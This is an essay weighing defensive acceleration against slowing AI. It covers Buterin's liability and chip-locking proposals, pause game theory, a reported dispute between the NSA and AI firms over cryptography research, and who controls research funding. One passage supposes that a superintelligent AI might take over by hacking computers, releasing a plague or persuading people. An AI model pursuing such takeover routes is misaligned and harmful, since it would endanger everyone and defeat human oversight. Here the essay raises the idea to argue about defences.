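Air filters, software patches and better public discussion take years to spread, and the technologies they guard against keep improving in the meantime. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) oppose holding anything back because they think faster progress itself protects people. Many AI safety researchers expect defences to come too late unless governments also slow the most dangerous work. Buterin takes a position between these two. He still wants to speed up most technology, but since 2025 he has also described ways of slowing AI down.

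### The case for speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. He writes that people invented indoor heating in response to cold and vaccines in response to pandemics. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, disease and friendly fire, and he calls the deaths that follow from holding it back "a form of murder".

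Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Andreessen blames their absence on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until somebody shows it is safe. Power companies burned coal instead, and the smoke has killed many people. But nuclear power was a substitute technology, so a funder practising differential technology development might well have backed it. The example is a good argument against judging a technology without asking what it would replace, but a weaker one against steering.

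Vaccines are a less helpful example because they came after centuries of epidemics. People survived smallpox and could learn from it, which might not be possible with a technology that could kill nearly everyone. Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors capture only about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions, and concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic. That may be true of useful inventions, but markets undersupply protection for the same reason, because those who provide it capture too little of its value.

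The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, debated Buterin in March 2026 in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The investment firm a16z, which Andreessen co-founded, re-released the episode in April as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). A few months later Verdon explained his position at length on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu.

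His slogan is "accelerate or die". He argues that anything that stops adapting eventually loses to something that doesn't. He imagines one Earth that stagnates under a world government and another that keeps accelerating. An asteroid wipes out the first because it lacks the protective technology that the second has developed. But McAleese estimates that a year's delay in AI adds almost nothing to the risk from natural disasters, so asteroids are a poor reason to hurry.

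Verdon also compares cautious people to investors who keep their money out of the market and never grow rich. The comparison works only for losses that an investor can recover from. If you repeatedly stake all your money on a bet that doubles it nine times out of ten and otherwise loses it all, you have only a 35 per cent chance of having any left after ten bets, even though the odds of each bet are good. Hsu suggested that people worried about AI would accept as much experimentation as possible, as long as disaster for humanity stayed very unlikely. Verdon replied that nobody can cut off the worst outcomes without losing the best ones. This may be true of a rule that slows all research, but screening orders for synthetic DNA does not stop anyone from inventing a better battery.

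Verdon says that people don't have the power to stop progress, but also that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He says he is trying to change government policy, public opinion and the design of computer chips. His claims about stopping and steering progress can both be true if people can change its details but not its general course. Differential technology development only requires that they can change the details.

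Verdon's argument about power is much stronger. A worldwide limit on AI would have to cover every laboratory, and he expects the body enforcing it to attract people who want power for its own sake. He thinks the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and everyone else. So he favours open-source models and a right to own computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms. He would counter misuse of AI with better AI that protects computers and public health.

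Buterin shares much of this fear. According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, he said in the debate that permanent authoritarian control worries him more than dangerous AI falling into the wrong hands. But he thinks somebody has to build protection on purpose, while Verdon expects it to emerge from competition. Verdon accepts that some light regulation might be right eventually, but he wants none until people understand how AI works. The Collingridge dilemma implies that it may be too late to change much by then.

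### Does faster science help defenders?

A more precise argument that speed favours defence is that governments and large companies can use the newest technology, while terrorist cells and other small groups mostly have to wait until it becomes cheap and easy to use. The faster technology improves, the further behind these small groups are at any moment. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) formalises this argument.

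Call the level of the newest technology A, and suppose that it grows by a fraction g each year. Small groups lag by T years, so they use technology at the level A / (1 + g)^T. Now suppose that AI closes a fraction x of the gap, for example by tutoring people who lack a laboratory training. Small groups then reach:

A / (1 + g)^T + x × (A − A / (1 + g)^T) = A × ((1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x)

Let s be the protection that large organisations get from each unit of technology, and o the harm that small groups can do with each unit. A cancels out, and the ratio of safe to offensive capability is:

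s / (o × ((1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x))

The table shows how far the lag multiplies s/o when T is 30 years.

| Yearly growth | AI closes none of the gap | AI closes half | AI closes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 2% | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 4% | 3.24 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 1.89 | 1 |

Without help from AI, doubling growth from 2 to 4 per cent nearly doubles the defenders' advantage. If AI closes half the gap, the same doubling increases that advantage by less than a fifth. The multiplier can never exceed 1/x, where x is the share of the gap that AI closes, so in this case no rate of growth can push it above 2. At 2 per cent growth, closing half the gap has the same effect as cutting the lag from 30 years to about 13.

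The formula also treats the lag as a fixed number of years. If faster growth also spreads technology faster, so that 4 per cent growth comes with a lag of 15 years, the multiplier is 1.80 and defenders gain nothing from the faster growth. Large organisations, such as hospitals, do not always use the newest technology. If harm is initially a hundred times easier than protection, multiplying the ratio by 1.81 still leaves attackers more than fifty times better placed.

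The most serious problem is that the formula describes a ratio. The small groups' own technology improves at the same rate as everybody else's, so faster growth also lets them make a pandemic virus sooner. Whether that matters more than the wider gap depends on what large organisations do with their head start. Clancy puts most of the arguments that better science reduces risk in an appendix, reasoning that the effect is probably small.

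Clancy's main calculation weighs the benefits of faster science against the harms of an earlier "time of perils", in which many more people can engineer viruses. It leaves out dangers from AI itself. If nothing threatens civilisation as a whole, faster science is worth it as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 per cent of the population each year, or roughly 12 million people today. In one forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have a good record on short-term questions, debated with subject experts. The tournament's forecasts are well below that threshold.

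The answer changes when the risk of extinction is included. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts make faster science a mistake for anyone who values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare, while the superforecasters' forecasts make it a mistake only for someone who values the distant future enormously. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, who have the better track record, although no one has a track record of forecasting extinction.

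A 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, summarised by Clancy, offers another argument for speed. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on staying alive. Growth may make each year more dangerous, but it also gets a society sooner to the point where it spends heavily on safety, so the total risk can fall. Health research has taken a rising share of research spending in rich countries for decades, which fits the model. But most of that money goes on diseases people already have, and the argument depends on people also paying for protection against diseases they have never seen.

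In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful technology from harmful technology. He wrote that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy responds that a few years could now be very valuable if AI is about to transform society and might bring better defences.

### When defences come too late

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades. They expect companies to build AI that far surpasses people in everything strategically important, and think human extinction is the default result. They rate four possible responses.

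| Response | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international "off switch", then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| A US government project races ahead of everyone | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

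The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop frontier AI work whenever they agreed to. Barnett and Scher want governments to build it now and later use it to halt that work, possibly for decades. They place defensive acceleration under light regulation, as a remedy for misuse. The table's ratings are their own judgements, and the low risks in the top row assume that a halt works. They concede that a halt would be difficult to put into practice, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

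Their objection is hardest to answer where one successful attack is enough and protection has to reach everyone. It is less persuasive for software, where the same AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. Filters and patches would be of limited use against a superintelligent AI with aims of its own. Buterin answers in *d/acc* that such a system would still need a way to take over. If it hacked computers, released a plague or persuaded people to trust it, it would meet cyber, biological and information defences. That makes those defences worth having, but it doesn't show they would hold against something much cleverer than the people who built them.

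Nielsen argued in a 2025 essay that people worry too much about whether a superintelligence would obey. An obedient one could still give its users the knowledge to make catastrophic weapons cheaply. Research that makes AI more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and so may bring this danger sooner.

The case for slowing down depends heavily on how soon dangerous capabilities arrive. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* puts the figure at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued for three years, it would grow about a thousandfold, and in that time a city might not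 even finish fitting air filters in its schools. However, the tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can do long tasks is not necessarily dangerous.

The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until recently, even the forecaster who expected it soonest put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Forecasts that changed this much in one revision could change again, in either direction.

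Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in three years and a defence against it in eight. Doubling the speed of work on the defence would deliver it in four years, still a year late. Delaying the capability by a year as well would close the gap. The most reasonable version of the objection to defensive acceleration is that, in cases like this, neither measure is enough alone. If the capability were twenty years away, the defence would arrive first without either measure.

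### Buterin's answer: liability and a pause button

Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his original essay, which offered no specific way to slow dangerous technologies. In *d/acc* he asks what rules he would support if superintelligence were perhaps five years away.

Buterin is wary of rules that fit only current technology. California's SB-1047, which never became law, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin also thinks that an AI disaster would most likely come from the armed forces, which governments normally exempt from their safety laws.

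Liability, meaning that whoever causes harm has to pay for it, avoids the first of these problems because the law doesn't have to describe the technology. Buterin would start with users, since they decide what an AI system does. Users who had to pay for damage would prefer tools that keep checking with them over systems that act alone. But users may be poor or anonymous, so he would also hold responsible the companies that build AI and those that offer it as a service. More unusually, he proposes making people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. This would give both a power company and a village clinic a strong reason to fix their software, but the clinic may have nobody to do the work.

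Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn a company $20 billion and carry a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the company ought to wait. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $5 billion, so it releases the model. Compulsory insurance would help, if any insurer could cover such a sum. Buterin acknowledges that liability also doesn't bind armed forces.

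If something stronger were necessary, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He suggests fitting industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones, with a secure component that lets them run only if they receive three signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Every chip would need the same signatures, so the signatories could not stop one country's chips while keeping another's running. The scheme would place little burden on developers until an emergency. Buterin thinks a year of urgent work during an emergency might achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

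The design deals well with military exemptions, since the chips work the same way whoever owns them. It is harder to reconcile with Buterin's condition about central authority. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could stop most of the world's AI, including systems that hospitals had come to depend on. If each had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, through error or coercion, the chance of an unnecessary shutdown would be about 3 per cent a year.

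The pause button would also take time to become useful. Suppose that the world's AI computing power doubles every year and that every new industrial chip has the lock from now on. Unlocked chips would still supply half of the total after a year and a tenth after a little over three years, which is when the signatories could first cut computing power by 90 per cent. A 99 per cent cut would take nearly seven years to become possible, unless owners retired or refitted their old chips. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the pause button would come too late as a defence, and governments would have to use ordinary legal orders to close data centres.

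Buterin presents both measures as stopgaps. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so a pause is worth having only if people use it to build lasting defences. Coinlive reported that in the debate with Verdon he said advanced AI would be safer in eight years than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year delay would not. He also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path.

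### Why would a rival stop?

A lasting pause needs the cooperation of the countries that host AI companies, the few firms that make advanced chips and the owners of large data centres. Verdon is sure that a pause would fail because the United States and China would both secretly carry on even if they agreed to it. The table gives illustrative payoffs for two countries, with the home country's payoff listed first.

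| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Home country pauses** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Home country continues** | 10, 0 | 3, 3 |

The home country scores higher by continuing, whether the rival stops (10 instead of 8) or continues (3 instead of 0). The rival reasons in the same way, so both continue and get 3, although both would prefer the 8 they would get if both stopped.

Inspection can change this. Suppose that when one country is caught cheating, the other resumes work, so the cheat loses its lead and both end up with 3. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 10 − 7p on average, which is less than 8 once p is above about 29 per cent, so inspectors would not have to be perfect. Frontier AI currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide, though Barnett and Scher warn that this could change.

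Fear can also change the incentive to cheat. A government that believed its secret project had at least a 20 per cent chance of destroying everyone would have no reason to cheat on a rival that had really stopped. But it would still want to continue if it thought the rival was cheating, so each government would need good evidence of whether the other had stopped.

However, leading alone may be worth more than the table assumes. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin described a worst case in which whoever first makes a great discovery, such as a way to multiply computing power by a hundred, can use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. If leading alone were worth 20 instead of 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed 71 per cent. Verdon's prediction is therefore reasonable for a government that expects such a leap and doesn't fear the technology, but it is too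 confident as a general rule.

Aschenbrenner proposes instead that the United States win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. Buterin objects that this combines the dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather limit everyone equally. His locked chips would make cheating harder, because stopping them would not depend on their owners keeping a promise. But a country that can make its own advanced chips could leave out the lock, so the agreement would have to cover chip factories as well as data centres.

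### The dispute over AI and encryption

Whether to slow research became a practical question in December 2026. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It reportedly wanted them to leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that unpublished breakthroughs at the two companies had alarmed the agency, but that nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption.

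The companies replied on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They announced no pause, but they had told the government about the weaknesses they found, restricted access to the findings and begun adding safeguards to stop their models helping people to develop new attacks. A day later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likened the agency's efforts to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA then disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The two sides have not publicly agreed on what the agency asked for.

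In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing cryptographic weaknesses carefully, but not for slowing the research. She thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Clancy found that independent discovery is more common when an idea is obviously important, which supports her view because a way to read other people's messages is obviously important to spy agencies.

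In cryptography, it is hard to speed up defence alone, because researchers learn which codes to trust by trying to break them. Pausing research on attacks would therefore also delay the replacement of weak codes. Suppose that a hostile group has a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a weakness by itself, and that replacing the affected encryption takes five years. The chance that the group finds a weakness before the replacement is finished is about 67 per cent. If further research shortened the replacement to three years but raised the yearly chance to 25 per cent, because results leak, the overall chance would fall to about 58 per cent, and Goldwasser would be right that the research should continue. If leaks raised the yearly chance above about 31 per cent, a pause would be safer.

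Neither figure is public, and the people who could best estimate them work for the companies or the agency. The companies have compromised by continuing the work but restricting access. This lowers the chance of a leak but may also slow the replacement, because banks, browser makers and the designers of new encryption are mostly outside the small group that knows what is wrong.

Designers can sometimes fix a weakness in a code without revealing it. In the 1970s, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking codes, strengthened the new American encryption standard against it, and kept the method secret after talking to the NSA. Academic researchers published the method only in about 1990, when the protection had been in use for years. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, and in 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 tried one key after another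 and broke the standard in under three days.

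## Who decides what is worth defending?

When the National Security Agency advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, the agency was responsible for both protecting American messages and reading other people's. The banks that came to rely on the standard had no say in how the agency balanced these two jobs. Many other choices about defensive technology are also made by a few people, who decide what counts as a threat and who counts as a defender.

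### Protecting bad governments as well as good ones

*Beyond defensive technology* argues that defensive technologies preserve the status quo. They make it harder to disturb, warn people of a disturbance or restore things afterwards, as a sprinkler does in a burning building. If the status quo is a dictatorship, these technologies help the dictator.

The essay's main example is research on making AI models robust, so that users cannot trick them into breaking their rules. This research can stop a model from helping a criminal. But a dictator could install robust models on every device in the country to watch what people do online, and use other models to remove opinions the government dislikes. If the government's opponents cannot trick these models, they lose one way of organising. Researchers who publish their methods have little control over who uses those methods.

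The best reply is in the same essay, which accepts that nearly everyone wants protection from fires, pandemics and machines that wear out. An air filter in a police station protects the prisoners as well as the officers, and hardly helps the government stay in power.

Some tools that protect against disease can also be used for political control. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, which restricted their movements as if they were an infection risk. Many of the customers had been trying to protest about frozen savings. The authorities later punished five officials. A health code can be misused like this, unlike an air filter, because it has to identify people and lets somebody refuse them entry. Both features are part of a tool's purpose, so a funder can check for them before the tool exists.

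This check does not settle every case. Encryption protects dissidents without giving anybody power over them, but it also hides images of child abuse. The essay suggests that releasing a defensive tool may still be right if it would protect many people and its misuse would harm relatively few. Somebody has to estimate both numbers, and a government and its opponents will disagree about which people to count as harmed.

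### More technology as the cure for technology

Nielsen complains that differential technology development treats technology as the cure for the problems technology causes. This complaint applies even to an invention that helps attackers and defenders equally, because the invention still shifts power to the people who build technology. Many people benefit from technology but experience it as something others do to them.

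The complaint also covers what such a programme leaves out. Nielsen counts voting and civil rights among the biggest advances in human history. He adds that progress sometimes means giving up a technology, as with asbestos and the pesticide DDT, and that people have been quite good at this even when the industry was very profitable. A foundation that accepts only technical proposals will never compare a better air filter with a law requiring landlords to ventilate their buildings.

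Supporters can reply that inventions and rules work together. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but in the early 1980s only about 40 per cent of people in the front seats of British cars wore one. After a law made them compulsory in 1983, the figure rose above 90 per cent. The law would have achieved nothing without the belt, but it increased the number of deaths the belt prevented. If a belt halves the wearer's risk of dying in a crash, and wearers and non-wearers crash equally often, belts prevent 20 per cent of deaths when 40 per cent of people wear them and 45 per cent when 90 per cent do. Without the law, even a perfect belt would have prevented only 40 per cent.

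The reply answers the complaint about neglected laws better than the one about power. A funder can easily pay for work on building standards alongside work on filters, but it is much harder to ensure that people who will never write software or design a filter have a real say in what engineers build for them.

### Tools that require a form of rule, and tools that suit one

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner separates technologies that require a particular form of rule from those that are merely compatible with it. The atomic bomb is of the first kind, because it is so dangerous that any society that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Solar power is of the second kind. Its supporters said it suited a decentralised, democratic society because households and villages could run it themselves, but a large company or a dictator can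 run it too.

Winner also describes how a design can favour some people without anyone intending it. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that only large farms could afford. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs. Tomatoes became cheaper to harvest, so a funder who considered only the general benefit might have called the project a success.

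Bostrom's scheme of wearable surveillance tags comes close to requiring central control, because somebody has to watch the recordings and send officers. Most of Buterin's favourite tools allow decentralisation but do not require it, so whether they stay decentralised depends on how people make, sell and run them. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at every stage of making solar panels. A village with panels can still have power when the national grid fails, but it probably depends on China for replacements. It is still more independent than a village with a diesel generator, which stops when the fuel runs out.

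Bitcoin is a harder case, because its designer meant it to work without any central authority. In June 2014 a single group of miners, GHash.IO, briefly controlled more than half of the computing power that secures the currency, enough to reverse its own payments or block other people's. Some members left, and the operator promised to stay below 40 per cent. Bitcoin's design allowed this concentration, so people had to correct it, as the Ethereum community did when too many users relied on Prysm. Buterin worries that a balance between many AI systems would be unstable for similar reasons, and Nielsen agrees, since information businesses often end up with one or two winners. Anyone who funds a tool because it is decentralised should keep checking how much of it the largest supplier controls and how easily users can leave.

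### Can anyone direct science?

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that no central authority should choose the direction of science. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. The fastest way to finish it is to let many helpers work in sight of each other, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can look for the next step. If one person directed them all, the group would work no faster than that person could think. Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's results.

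Polanyi also argues that nobody can foresee what a discovery will be good for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses for relativity. Neither could think of one, and the first atomic bombs exploded within a few months. He concludes that "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." Polanyi therefore rejects only half of differential technology development. He accepts that a government can stop a whole branch of research, as the Soviet Union did with genetics for 25 years, but not that it can steer research towards useful results.

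Polanyi's evidence from British universities is weaker. In 1945 the body that distributed their public money asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. The Society's committees took a year to produce a few recommendations, which had almost no effect. Nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of physical chemistry, told him about the one that concerned his field. The episode shows that a list with no money attached changes little. A funder who pays for neglected work has much more influence.

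The story about the bomb also partly supports the other side. By January 1945 the American government had employed more than 100,000 people to build one, so the use that Polanyi and Russell did not think of was the goal of a huge, secret government programme. Polanyi is right that Einstein could not have foreseen it in 1905. But he explicitly sets aside industrial and government laboratories, which develop most vaccines, filters and security tools. His argument is a good reason not to judge basic physics by its expected contribution to defence, but it is not much of an objection to paying engineers to make a better respirator.

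Von Schomberg (2019) points out in *Why Responsible Innovation?* that economic considerations already drive public and private research funding, so science is steered even when nobody sets out to steer it. Drug companies, for example, neglect malaria because treatments for people in rich countries are more profitable. Von Schomberg also quotes an estimate that only 10 per cent of the world's health research money goes to the diseases that cause 90 per cent of the burden.

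Polanyi wanted scientific opinion to guide grants towards the most promising scientists and subjects. That would reduce the influence of profit, but scientific promise is different from public need. Physicists may learn nothing new from a trial of air purifiers in care homes, even if it matters a great deal to the residents. Polanyi's free society gives "no part to the popular will" in the pursuit of excellence, so the residents could not object. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings about economic influence seriously but thinks his conclusions need moderating. One moderate version would let funders choose the problem, such as airborne disease, and researchers choose the methods, while leaving much of basic science alone.

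### Funders and gatekeepers that nobody elected

If money steers invention anyway, the people who hold it have power that no voter gave them. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, can decide to spend millions on detecting new viruses and nothing on some other danger. The political theorist Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power by the rich. Donors often get tax relief, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost without having a say in the decision.

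Reich also gives the best defence of foundations, which is that they can fund slow, risky experiments that voters and shareholders would not wait for. If an experiment works, a government can adopt it. Von Schomberg says that malaria research depends heavily on the Gates Foundation. The foundation is unelected, but most people with malaria also have no vote in the rich countries whose governments could have funded the research instead.

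Having several funders also helps, because an applicant rejected by one can try another. Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation, for instance, disagree about early warning. But this helps less if the funders think alike. Coefficient Giving's money comes largely from a Facebook fortune, Balvi's from cryptocurrency and the OpenAI Foundation's from AI. People who made their money in software may well agree about which dangers are interesting, and a danger that interests none of them could go unfunded.

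AI companies also choose the defenders when they offer trusted access. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a powerful security model and ten of them are attackers. A check that stops 90 per cent of attackers but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of honest applicants lets in one attacker and turns away about 50 defenders. A stricter check that stops 99 per cent of attackers but rejects 30 per cent of honest applicants will probably let in no attackers, but it turns away about 300 defenders. The company has to decide how many organisations it would leave unprotected to keep out one attacker, and it can make that decision alone.

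Some applicants are also hard to classify. A government agency may protect hospitals at home and break into computers abroad, and a human rights group may want to study spyware that an allied government uses.

Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs went through a similar change. In the United States the law now lists the grounds for barring someone from this work, the FBI checks applicants, and people who are refused can appeal. AI companies can fairly reply that new models arrive every few months and a legislature could take years to write such rules. Releasing a model to everyone would also be a choice made without a vote. These points justify private vetting for a time, but companies could already publish their criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an outside body hear appeals.

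### What responsible innovation adds

Responsible innovation, an approach to research policy developed mostly in Europe, addresses who takes part in such decisions. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known version in 2013, with four demands. The table applies them to a system that monitors wastewater for new viruses.

| Demand | What researchers and funders should do | Possible question about wastewater monitoring |
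|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Explore what might happen, including unintended effects | Could police use the samples to look for illegal drugs? |
| Reflexivity | Examine their own aims and assumptions | Did the team choose wastewater because it already owned the equipment? |
| Inclusion | Listen early to the public and others with a stake | What would people whose homes have no sewers prefer? |
| Responsiveness | Change direction as a result | Would the funder delete data, move the sensors or stop? |

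The three also worked alongside a British geoengineering project called SPICE, which planned to pump water up a long hose to a balloon to test equipment for cooling the climate. According to Fondazione Bassetti (2013), an independent panel judged the team's answers to a set of criteria and advised the research councils on whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions. The panel asked for more work, and the councils postponed the test. In 2012 the project's leader cancelled it, citing a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for geoengineering. Public opposition was not the main cause. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues found in discussion groups that almost everyone would have allowed the test, though few were comfortable with using the technology itself.

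Responsible innovation involves checking whether anyone outside a project could change or stop it. Defensive acceleration mostly leaves that question open, so a funder could use both.

The European Commission announced in 2011 that it would reorganise European research around responsible innovation, according to REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's assessment of university research. But Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, argue that the approach neglects accountability. Officials often start with a technology that powerful organisations already favour and then look for problems it might solve. They invite the public to discuss how to introduce it after others have made the main commitments.

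Genus and Stirling conclude that "the most responsible way to govern innovation is by democracy itself". They also draw on Collingridge's advice to judge a technology by its present qualities instead of by forecasts of its effects. Collingridge distrusted projects that take a long time to build, come in large units, cost a lot at the start and depend on specialised infrastructure, because mistakes in them are expensive to correct. A national missile shield has all four features, while portable air filters have none, and a school that regrets buying them can stop using them.

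People can apply this test without agreeing on whether a technology is defensive, but it favours small steps. Genus and Stirling concede that small steps may be too slow for problems such as climate change, and the same could be true of AI. They also note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how to give those people real influence.

Von Schomberg suggests looking for shared values in treaties and constitutions, which citizens can ask courts to enforce. In 2018 a Dutch appeal court ruled for Urgenda, a citizens' group that had sued the government for doing too little about climate change. The court relied on the state's duty to protect its citizens' lives. Such a duty could support a claim that a government has neglected pandemic defences, but it would not help a judge choose between respirators and virus detection. It would also be much harder to use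 against a private foundation.

### Has public participation changed research decisions?

In 2008 members of the British public helped a research council choose topics for a large programme on nanotechnology in medicine. Richard Jones, a physicist who advised the research councils, describes the process in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*. Groups of 22 people met in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea to discuss six possible topics with scientists. They preferred early diagnosis and better delivery of drugs to the right part of the body. They worried that devices that both diagnose and treat patients might take control away from the patient. The council's expert advisers then recommended the two topics the public liked best.

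Times Higher Education's *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public* reported that Jones knew of no other public consultation, in Britain or elsewhere, that had tangibly determined funding. In *What the public think about nanomedicine*, Jones objected to that headline because the participants had strongly supported the research as a whole. The council also wrote to Times Higher Education that the decision concerned a single call for proposals and that it had taken advice from researchers and users too. The advisers might have picked the same topics without the workshops, but Jones said the discussions had given the council something to consider that was not obvious.

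The topics that participants ranked lower included using nanotechnology to control germs, for instance with surfaces that kill viruses. They may have been right, since Covid later turned out to spread mainly through the air. But wider participation will not necessarily direct more money to defence, because people may care more about illnesses they already know.

Patients would often choose different research from the research companies fund. Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the treatments in registered trials with British research priorities that patients, carers and doctors had jointly agreed. Drugs made up about 18 per cent of the treatments in the shared priorities but 86 per cent of those in commercial trials. The comparison does not show that asking patients has corrected this mismatch.

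People have sometimes had more influence when nobody invited them to take part. In the late 1980s American AIDS activists protested against the drug regulator because testing new treatments took so long. Within a few years some patients could get experimental drugs before the trials ended, and activists sat on the committees that planned the trials. The activists knew a great deal about the disease and had an urgent reason to act, but few people will campaign like that about a pandemic that hasn't happened.

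Local government can give ordinary people more formal power. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different organisms, because residents feared that a dangerous microbe might escape. It then asked a board of residents, mostly non-scientists, to study the risks. After months of hearings the board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the national ones, and in 1977 the council made these law. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge, partly because they knew what the rules were.
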